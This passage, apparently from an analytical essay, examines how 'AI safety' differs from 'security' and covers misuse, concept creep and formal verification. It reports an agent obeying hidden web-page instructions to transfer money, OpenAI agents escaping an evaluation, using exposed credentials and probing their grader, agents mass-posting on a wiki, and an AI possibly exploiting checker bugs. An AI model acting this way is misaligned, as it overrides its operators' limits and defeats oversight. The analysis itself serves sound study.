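There is a reasonable motive for this, because a company that wants to protect users has to consider harm that occurs with or without an attacker. The paper is about AI agents and gives examples of both. In one, an agent fetches a web page that contains hidden instructions to transfer money, and obeys them. In another, an agent asked to plan an efficient day for someone cancels their doctor's appointment, although no attacker is involved.

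But for its experiments, the paper divided its dataset of 10,796 recorded runs of an AI research assistant into a security part and a safety part. Both parts consist mostly of attacks. The safety part tests whether an attacker can get the assistant to produce harmful content, so "safety" there refers to the kind of harm and has little to do with accidents. Users of the data can see this from the description of the tests, which is more helpful than any of the definitions.

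The paper also counts bias as a safety problem, giving the example of an agent that rejects job applications from a minority group. The British institute had ruled out a focus on bias in February 2025, on the day "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name.

### One hack, two explanations

The word people choose can affect what they try to fix. In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, a much larger version of case 5, hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

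Kapoor and Narayanan describe how two professional communities explained the incident. Many people in AI safety saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents had the wrong goals, which implies that OpenAI should train them differently. They expected such incidents to get worse as models become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. Many cybersecurity practitioners thought OpenAI had neglected basic security precautions.

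Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security practitioners. They believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the hack, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, and they agree with the safety community that new research and new policies are urgent. Their view seems right about the Hugging Face incident, but it is less reassuring about a future agent that can get around any control its developers know how to build.

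Some security specialists also feel left out. In September 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two others briefed US senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026) objected in *Secure What Is Already Here* that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response.

People also disagree about what makes the public safer. A developer might call its model safe because it refuses to help with hacking. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that such restrictions make everyone less safe, because defenders need the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses. He says attackers can use freely downloadable models that are only a few months behind. He would make the abilities widely available in closed models and watch for abuse. His argument depends on defenders adopting the tools faster than attackers do, but a model can be "safe"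 in the sense that it refuses without making the public any safer.

### Translating *ānquán*

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Translated word for word into Chinese, the two names are the same, because *ānquán* means both safety and security.

The Center for AI Policy says that English is one of the few languages to separate safety from security. French also separates them, but not consistently. In the French nuclear industry *sûreté* means safety, while in French aviation it means security.

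The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators can usually tell which to use from the neighbouring words. *Shípǐn ānquán* is food safety and *guójiā ānquán* is national security, because English already has those phrases. With AI, translators have to choose. The Chinese standards committee TC260 issued a white paper in 2019 and a governance framework in 2024, and both titles contain the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" followed by *ānquán*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the first as a white paper on AI "security" standardization, while the committee's own English title for the second is "AI Safety Governance Framework".

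The same Chinese word was translated as "security" in earlier English titles and "safety" in later ones, so someone who read only the English titles might conclude that China had moved from security to safety while Britain moved the other way. Some translators write "safety/security" or add a note with the original term. This is clumsy, but it stops readers from mistaking the translator's choice for the Chinese government's.

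### What listeners take the words to mean

Kyle told the Commons committee that the new name brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He gave no evidence for this, and no survey or experiment seems to have tested what people understand by "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" when the words describe an AI system.

Experts interviewed by Axios agreed on the meaning of "AI security" but not of "AI safety". Some used "safety" to mean reliability, such as a self-driving car stopping at a red light. Others included deepfakes, biased decisions and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would see safety as censorship, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Axios spoke to only a few specialists, and patients or hospital managers might answer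 quite differently.

A useful and inexpensive experiment could test how people understand these words. Researchers could tell one group that a hospital's assistant is "safe", another that it is "secure" and a third that it is "trustworthy", and ask each group which of the five cases the hospital has ruled out. If most people who heard "safe" thought it ruled out the leak in case 3, a vendor that used the word to mean only protection from accidents would be misleading them, even if its definition was correct.

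## Should safety include deliberate misuse?

People who disagree about whether safety should include deliberate misuse are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the people responsible for AI safety should also try to stop users from doing harm on purpose. Others are asking whether a hospital should be able to assume, when a vendor says its assistant is safe, that the assistant won't help a criminal. The best arguments for including misuse are about what safety teams should work on, while the best arguments against it are about what a vendor's claim of safety should cover.

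Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This covers harms whether or not anyone intends them, and their examples include helping terrorists.

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is closer to a claim about a system in a particular setting. On its own, this definition does not exclude criminal use, so it also covers case 4, in which a user gets malicious software from the hospital's assistant. But Habli then treats malicious harm as a security event, so both sides could cite him.

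*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a later paper that he co-wrote, also uses "safety" to cover some misuse. It calls the traditional kind of safety "downstream", because engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. "Upstream" safety concerns a model that people could put to many uses, and includes whether the model will explain how to make bombs.

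### How much of the risk is deliberate

If safety excluded everything intentional, it would leave out about a third of the risks in the AI Risk Repository, a database led by researchers at MIT that collects risks from published lists and classifications. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies 1,480 of them by cause. The documents presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and mostly didn't specify the intent behind the rest.

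"Intentional" is much broader than "malicious" here. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that replaces its receptionists with AI expects them to lose their jobs, so by this definition the job losses are intentional, even though the company is only trying to save money.

The share of risks that involve malicious people is a better measure of misuse. An earlier edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) put 16% of its 1,612 risks under "malicious actors and misuse", and such risks appeared in 71% of the documents.

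The repository seems to treat some misuse as a safety problem, although it lists misuse separately from "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The safety category includes dangerous capabilities, such as developing weapons, which are described in the repository as potential causes of mass harm through malicious people as well as faulty systems.

These figures can't settle whether safety should include misuse. They count entries in lists, so phishing can appear ten times if ten authors mention it, and a risk that could kill millions counts as much as a minor inconvenience. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe the risks were, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify them in the same way. They also searched for documents about "risk", "harm" and "hazard", but not "safety", so although the figures are evidence of what people worry about, they aren't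 evidence of whether people call it safety.

### The same injury, and sometimes the same safeguard

The simplest argument for including misuse is that victims suffer the same harm whether it was accidental or deliberate. An overdose does the same damage to a patient whether a nurse trusted the assistant's faulty arithmetic or a murderer asked it how much to give. Traditional safety engineering partly supports this argument. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a definition very like the one in Guide 51, which limits the kinds of harm but not the intentions behind them.

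Hospitals use a second check to prevent dosing mistakes, and locked cabinets and the police to prevent murders. Harm to the patient is a good reason to prevent both, but it doesn't show that the same people should prevent them or that one word should cover both.

The argument for treating accidents and deliberate misuse together is stronger when one safeguard works against both. An assistant that refuses to calculate doses for anyone except a pharmacist obstructs both a nurse and a murderer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. A developer that removes the bomb-making instructions from that text makes them harder for terrorists to get, and also protects a curious teenager who might have tried them.

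How far this argument applies depends on how much misuse a developer can prevent by changing the model. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that such changes can't prevent much. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse a manager who wanted to remind the staff about a deadline.

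They made a similar point about biological weapons. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped one would be for it to refuse all bioengineering requests. They allowed a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Developers can also review all of an account's requests together, which is easier than judging each one as it arrives. A single request for a program that encrypts files could come from anyone. If the same account then asks how to hide the program from antivirus software and how to word a ransom note, the developer has much more reason to suspect ransomware.

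Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also said that training models to refuse some requests was useful. Their phishing example depends on what information the model has, so making the model more capable doesn't fully answer it. But an AI agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page has much more information than a chatbot that only writes the email, so it is more likely to recognise the scam.

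Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as part of AI safety and call it the biggest recent source of worry about AI safety. But they reject the idea that a developer can make a model safe from misuse and then sell it to anyone for any purpose. If they are right, people working on safety should think about misuse, but a vendor that says "our model is safe" can't honestly mean that nobody will be able to misuse it.

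### Whose job is it?

Misuse may also be neglected if nobody calls it safety. A developer that takes its definitions of "misuse" and "security" from two different standards can end up with no team responsible for the user in case 4. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry more generally that drawing a narrow boundary around safety leaves useful research neglected, and they would like AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

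Harding and Kirk-Giannini support this by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophes from future AI systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community, which has neither restriction, would prevent the most harm.

This is plausible, but partly because they stipulate that the unrestricted community chooses its projects well. A real field with a broad definition of safety might still follow fashion or the preferences of its largest funder. Their argument is a good reason to choose projects on their merits, but a weaker reason to expect that a broader definition would make people do so.

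An organisation can also make someone responsible for misuse without calling it safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has a criminal misuse team, which can investigate fraud without first settling what "safety" means. Dividing the work this way is harder for a small vendor with one safety engineer and no misuse team. If the engineer's job description covers only accidents, the vendor may not consider criminal use of its product until it has happened.

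### Adversaries who adapt

The strongest argument for keeping misuse separate from safety is that criminals adapt to safeguards. A good record with ordinary users is therefore poor evidence of how well a system will resist criminals, and it is also harder to know when a safeguard against them is good enough.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) describes the difference between safety and security as one of "end state". Engineers can stop reducing a safety risk when society tolerates what remains, although they have to reassess it as conditions change. Security against an adversary who adapts has no such point, so the system's owner has to decide what is good enough.

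The difference seems smaller in practice. Banks tolerate some card fraud because preventing all of it would cost more than the fraud does and annoy honest customers. Voters put up with some burglary for similar reasons. A society can have a tolerable level of crime, just as it has a tolerable level of road deaths. But the amount of crime can change quickly when criminals learn a new method, so evidence about misuse goes out of date sooner than evidence about accidents.

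People can also use one word for problems that need different methods, as they do with fire safety and food safety. Engineers sometimes analyse accidents and attacks together. Singhal cites an approach by Young and Leveson that starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. At the hospital, one such loss is a patient receiving a wrong dose. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every dose helps whether the error came from the assistant, a careless nurse or an attacker's email.

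The fact that adversaries adapt is a good reason to make separate claims about accidents and misuse, but not to keep misuse out of safety work. A vendor might have excellent evidence that its assistant rarely makes mistakes, but have tested it against hostile users for only a week. If the vendor calls the assistant "safe" in both senses, a hospital buying it can't tell that the evidence on misuse is much weaker.

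### Does a broad definition excuse the criminal?

If a criminal uses an AI assistant to write malicious software, calling this a safety failure may lead people to blame the vendor instead of the criminal. For the same reason, knife makers would object if every stabbing were called a failure of knife safety.

However, blaming one person doesn't require excusing another. A pharmacist who sells a controlled drug without asking for a prescription does wrong, and so does the customer who uses it to poison someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from beneficial ones, though in 2024 they said there was no legal way to make developers do so.

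Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why companies might like a broad definition of safety. If people believe that developers can fix misuse in the model, a developer is responsible only when its safeguards fail. On this view, the developer isn't responsible for the phishing email, because no safeguard failed. A narrower definition of model safety would leave open who is responsible for the harm from the phishing, which is awkward but more accurate.

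The worry about blame is therefore a good argument against making developers pay for every crime, but it has little bearing on how to use the word "safety", because courts and legislatures can decide how much a developer owes a victim whichever word people use.

### Concept creep

The last objection is that a word that covers everything stops being informative. Fearnley and Habli examine this using "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as one-off or unintentional acts (Haslam's "vertical creep"), and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or harassing someone online (his "horizontal creep").

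Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has crept horizontally and vertically since people began applying the word to AI. Horizontal creep added systemic injustices, such as biased hiring, and existential risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control and causes an irreversible catastrophe. Safety engineers had mostly considered physical injury and severe psychological damage, and vertical creep added milder effects on mood and wellbeing.

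Deliberate misuse isn't one of their main examples of creep. It appears mostly in lists they cite from other people, including one from a paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Their own closest example is propaganda, which they classify as a systemic injustice because it damages democracy.

This makes sense because their starting definition is about kinds of harm. If a terrorist uses AI to help build a bomb, the victims' injuries are the kind safety engineers have always tried to prevent, though the cause may be unfamiliar to an engineer who is used to worn brakes. Including the bomb in "AI safety" therefore stretches the term less than including a biased hiring decision does.

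Fearnley and Habli think creep has benefits. It encourages people to consider more of the ways an AI system can do harm, and how those harms affect each other. It may also improve safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify calling a system safe. When "safety" could mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

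The drawbacks of defining safety broadly include confusion and quarrels. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US agency that protects workers from injury to also prevent discrimination and save the jobs of laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli also cite the danger of "safetywashing", in which companies present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

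Some researchers worry that new concerns will crowd out old ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) to see which risks AI safety researchers study and what remedies they propose. Fearnley and Habli quote Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's complaint that attention to existential risk has "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering work on reliable systems. Attention to misuse could have a similar effect if, for example, a developer's safety team spends the year on bioterrorism and so may never get round to preventing wrong doses.

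Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their broad definition includes everything, because it excludes work on whether a company's power over people is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. This is a fair defence of the definition as a way to name a field. But the definition wouldn't help a hospital much, because a vendor could work on AI safety in this sense for years without doing anything about doses or hackers.

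They also point out that narrow definitions can mislead. If safety means only future catastrophes, a company can talk about safety constantly while opposing rules on the harm its products cause now. A company can therefore exploit a definition that is too narrow as well as one that is too broad.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the creep has been good or bad overall. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, and that keeping the traditional definition could miss serious harms. Their request that people be explicit about what they mean is reasonable advice for anyone writing a safety case, but it won't help much with a one-word claim in an advertisement.

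### A gun in a safe

Singhal accepts the broad meaning of safety but denies that AI companies provide it. He argues that their frontier safety frameworks provide security, and that calling this safety is misleading.

Besides the difference in end state, he distinguishes safety from security by reference, meaning the standard that people measure a system against, and by scope. People measure safety against the risk that society is willing to tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. Safety covers the whole system, including its users and the misuse that designers can foresee, while security protects a boundary, often around a single component.

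By these tests, the frameworks look like security. The developers choose the thresholds, and they mostly judge their safeguards by what the model can do and how well they have contained it. They do this even for biological and chemical weapons, where the concern is harm to the public. Singhal notes that Meta promises to keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable.

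Singhal illustrates the difference between security and safety with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, because nobody unauthorised can use it. A society is safe when people aren't shooting each other, which depends on laws, training and social norms as well as on locks. Singhal therefore includes deliberate misuse within safety, but he doesn't think a developer can establish safety just by controlling the model.

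According to Singhal, the strongest objection is that the frameworks already consider how people will use a model, assess the harm that remains and make someone in the company responsible. He replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. He says his argument is about definitions, and he leaves open how well the safeguards work.

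Singhal's definition of security seems too broad, though. A hospital writes its own handwashing rules and enforces them within its own walls. This fits what he says about reference and scope, but handwashing is a safety measure, and nobody would call it a security measure.

The stronger part of his argument is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer can meet every commitment in its framework even if nobody outside the company has agreed to the remaining risk. That would be a problem even if everyone agreed to call the framework "security".

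### When the system itself breaks in

Case 5, in which the assistant gets round an access restriction to finish its task, is different from both accidents and misuse. Nobody asked the assistant to bypass the restriction, so there is no human attacker. But the assistant looked for a way past it and found one, so it didn't simply break down either.

The same was true of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. After the agents got out of the test environment, they used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI calls their actions "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

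Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents usually assume that the system isn't searching for gaps in their precautions. That assumption doesn't fit this case, although the word "unintended" makes it sound like an accident. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an internal system in June, and OpenAI responded by closing some of the routes they had used. Days later, agents found a different weakness in the same software.

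The language of attacks doesn't fit well either. In a threat model of this incident, the attacker would be OpenAI's own product, running on OpenAI's computers and trying to do well in a test OpenAI had set. The threat of prison, which might deter a human hacker, doesn't deter these agents. OpenAI still has to use this language in places, and describes a file that one of its agents made as "attacker-controlled".

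OpenAI's report accommodates both explanations that outsiders gave, with separate chapters on "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment". But it leaves open whether the incident was a failure of safety, security or both.

The AI Risk Repository's definition of intent doesn't settle whether the break-in was intentional. If "intentional" means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, the break-in was arguably intentional for the agents and unintentional for OpenAI. The repository allows only one answer for each risk, so whoever classified this one would first have to decide whose goal counts. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an incident database, treats the escape as a malfunction or a failure of containment. An AI system wrote that explanation, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

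Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, compares the incident with one at Anthropic. Anthropic had misconfigured a test environment, so its models could reach real systems, which they took to be part of the exercise. The Anthropic incident is closer to case 1, in which the assistant misreads a request and deletes patient records. OpenAI's agents, however, seem to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

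Sancho, who works for a security company, thinks the remedy is much the same for both. Developers should limit what agents can reach and what they are allowed to do. The hospital could follow this advice without deciding whether case 5 is an accident or an attack, because if the assistant can't reach the closed folder, why it might try matters less.

Singhal objects to saying that a model "went rogue", because this describes a gap in human judgment as if it were something the machine did. OpenAI's timeline partly supports him. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents broke out again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

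### The incident that nobody had to report

A different incident suggests that events that fit neither vocabulary can go unreported. In September 2026, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing on a German wiki for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode.

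In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment". It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that "don't look like traditional security incidents", and promised to publish a reporting framework.

This is some evidence for the argument that problems get neglected when they don't belong to an established category. However, the missing standard may not be why OpenAI stayed quiet. Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said executives had pressured them not to talk about the incident. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A company can disclose an embarrassing incident without a standard, but it can more easily defend staying quiet when there isn't one.

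The case for calling these incidents safety failures is stronger than the case for calling deliberate misuse a safety failure. There is no criminal involved, so the label doesn't shift blame from a criminal to the developer. It also stretches the word "safety" only a little, since people already expect a safe machine not to do dangerous things that nobody asked for. But the argument about adversaries who adapt still applies, because an agent that looks for ways round a restriction can defeat precautions that would stop an ordinary fault. A vendor that wants to call its assistant safe in case 5 should therefore test the assistant as if it were an intruder, even if no malicious user has ever used it.

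## What verifiable safety means

A vendor that calls its assistant "verifiably safe" may only mean that it has stated its claim precisely enough for someone else to check. The vendor may instead mean that somebody has checked the assistant against written requirements, or has proved mathematically that the assistant, or part of it, can't do a particular thing. In 2026, AI made such proofs much less work to produce, but mostly for ordinary software and not for AI models.

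### A claim that somebody else can check

In a note to its definition of trustworthiness in TS 5723, ISO/IEC writes that verifiability includes measurability and "demonstrability by means of objective evidence", which doesn't require a proof. A pharmacist could verify in this sense that an assistant gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 doses wrong by checking a large sample of its doses, but couldn't verify that it "puts patients first", because that claim doesn't specify anything to measure.

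A verifiable claim can still be false. If the assistant actually gets 1 in 50 doses wrong, the claim about doses remains verifiable, and the pharmacist will soon find that it is false. "Verifiable" means that a check is possible, while "verified" means that somebody has done it. A buyer who reads "verifiably safe" in an advertisement could easily assume that somebody has already done the check.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues used "verifiable" in this weak sense in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an influential report on how AI developers could earn trust. Many developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the developers followed them. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to make claims that people could test with evidence and argument, even if the tests could only show that a claim was more or less likely to be true. Their proposals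 included rewards for people who find safety problems, shared records of incidents, and more computing power for academics, who otherwise couldn't examine what companies had built.

### Meeting the requirement and having the right one

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its written requirements, and "validation" to mean checking that those requirements are what the system's users need.

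Suppose the hospital's vendor requires the assistant to ask for confirmation before it deletes any file, and verifies that it always does. In case 1, a clerk asks it to clear out duplicate files. The assistant misreads the request, lists 4,000 files with patient records among them, and asks whether to go ahead. The clerk doesn't have time to check them all and clicks "yes", so the assistant deletes the records even though it has met its requirement. If the vendor had watched some clerks at work, it might have required the assistant to keep deleted files for 30 days instead.

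A mathematical proof is a very thorough kind of verification, but it doesn't replace validation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had a model translate some of the company's code into formal mathematics. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that a run like this doesn't yet answer "is this code correct?", because somebody still has to decide what correct behaviour is. Their employer sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe that experts are still necessary. They are still right, because a proof that the assistant always asks for confirmation wouldn't have saved the records.

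### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious proposal for verifiable safety is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically what the system must or must not bring about;
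- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof, but it can also be a limit on the probability of failure.

A simple example is an AI controller for a pump that gives a patient a painkiller every hour. The world model is that the patient's body removes 20% of the drug each hour. If *x* is the amount in the blood now and *u* is the next dose, the amount after that dose is

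0.8*x* + *u*.

The specification is that the amount must never exceed 10 units. Suppose the pump has a limiter that blocks any dose above 2 units. The patient starts with none of the drug. If the amount is at most 10 after one dose, it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 after the next, so it never exceeds 10. The proof holds however the controller chooses its doses, so nobody has to understand the neural network inside it.

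But the proof covers only patients who fit the world model. A patient with damaged kidneys might remove only 10% of the drug each hour. If the controller gives 2 units every time, the seventh dose takes that patient to 10.4 units, even though every line of the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a conservative world model where feasible. The engineers could allow for patients who remove as little as 5% of the drug an hour. The limiter would then have to block any dose above 0.5 units, since 0.95 × 10 + 0.5 = 10. That protects the patient with damaged kidneys but may leave most of the others in pain. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, similarly warns that systems designed around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that they are less safe.

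### Can this work for a general-purpose model?

The pump's world model has to describe one drug in one patient. A general-purpose assistant affects the world mostly through people, who act on its letters, code and advice, so its world model might have to predict what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needn't be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. This is a good answer for the pump, whose engineers can ignore things like the weather, but it is less helpful for a specification such as "don't harm anyone", since almost anything could be relevant to it.

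Writing the specification is also difficult. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal methods often can't verify semantic properties, which are about meaning and seldom have a mathematical form. "The dose is at most 2 units" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for "this letter doesn't mislead the patient".

A third difficulty is the size of the networks. ACAS Xu, a popular test for tools that verify neural networks, is a family of networks designed to stop drones colliding with other aircraft. Each has about 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than a modern language model. The workshop's participants liked the idea of proving limits on a network's behaviour, but reported that strong limits are hard to achieve for language models in practice. The property that researchers can prove is often local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change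 the output, even if that output is dangerous.

The best reply to all three objections is to prove something about the software around the model, such as the pump's limiter. That proof holds however large or poorly understood the model is. A developer can also have the model write an ordinary program together with a proof about that program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this to make formal verification mainstream, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Both approaches prove something narrower than that the AI is safe, though the result is still useful. In the hospital's case, it is that the pump can't give more than 2 units an hour.

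Kleppmann's prediction held up well. By November 2026, Keles could write in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it was hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream, though he added that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

World models have progressed more slowly than proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and refine them with experience. It cites methods that learn a simplified model and measure how far it departs from the original, but the paper is mostly a research plan. In *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026), Yu reviewed 163 works on AI systems that learn to predict the results of their actions, and concluded that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety. A model of drug levels that is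 right about 99 patients in 100 could still lead the pump to overdose the other one.

This helps to explain why the successes of 2026 were in software. Engineers can write a good world model of a computer chip because its manual specifies what each instruction does, but no such manual exists for patients.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of these successes. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

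The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or running code on many automatically generated inputs. A fuzz test is a small program that passes each input to one entry point of a library, and the fuzzer checks for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude proved them for 239 entry points.

One of the libraries Claude worked on was libexpat, which reads XML files. For one entry point of a library like this, the theorem is roughly that, given any input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program finishes normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer has put in the code).

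A claim about "any input" is much stronger than testing can support. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, a 16-digit number.

A proof can cover every possible input because it deals with whole groups of inputs at once. Suppose a program sets aside 32 bytes of memory for a patient's name and copies in whatever name it receives. A longer name will overwrite the neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The programmer adds a rule that rejects any name longer than 32 bytes. Now a name of 32 bytes or less fits, and if the name is longer, the program copies nothing. Those two cases cover every possible name. Real programs need far more cases. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a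 Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

The theorem has limits in several directions, which the table sets out using the accounts by EconoTimes and OpenNET.

| | Covered by the proof | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code | The compiled test program for one entry point | Other ways of using the library |
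| Computer | A mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other kinds of chip, and hardware that misbehaves |
| Way of running | One thread (one sequence of steps at a time), with all the code in a single file | Several threads at once, or code that the program loads from other files as it runs |
| Behaviour | Finishing normally | Other bugs, including most wrong answers |

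The last row matters most to a patient. A library that read "5 mg" in a file as "50 mg" and then finished normally would satisfy the theorem, unless a programmer had included an assertion that checked for this error. The row on computers matters too, because most hospital computers don't use RISC-V chips. Compiling the same library for another chip produces different instructions, and the proof doesn't automatically apply to them.

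Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. Where it had to change the code before proving the theorem, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so a hospital that hasn't installed the repair gets no benefit from the proof.

Some of the project's other results go beyond crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the usual one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the mismatches were known edge cases. The proof was verification, and the comparison was a form of validation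 because it tested whether the formal description matched the Python that people use.

### What a proof takes for granted

Trust in a formal proof depends on the program that checks it. Rocq checked the library proofs, and many other projects use a checker called Lean. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a bug in Lean let it accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic's formalisation of the genuine proof ran to 13 million lines. The bug doesn't cast doubt on the genuine proof, and Lean's developers have fixed it. But Kleppmann had called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That is probably true of honest mistakes, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might search for such a bug, much as OpenAI's agents tried to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

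A proof also doesn't rule out bugs in code it doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside any Lean program. The library proofs reduce this danger because they cover the finished machine code, so they would also catch a mistake the compiler introduced.

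People who write proofs can also assume whatever they like. Lean accepts any statement labeled an axiom, so someone who adds the axiom "this assistant is harmless" can prove in one line that the assistant is harmless. Real assumptions are more sensible but can still be large. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed an announcement that SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, had itself been formally verified. Some of the verification's assumptions were standard, such as the correctness of Lean. Others weren't, including "memory consistency", which roughly means that the system reads back from memory what it last wrote there. The developers' announcement listed these assumptions, but a customer who saw only the words "formally verified" wouldn't know about them.

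### Hostile inputs

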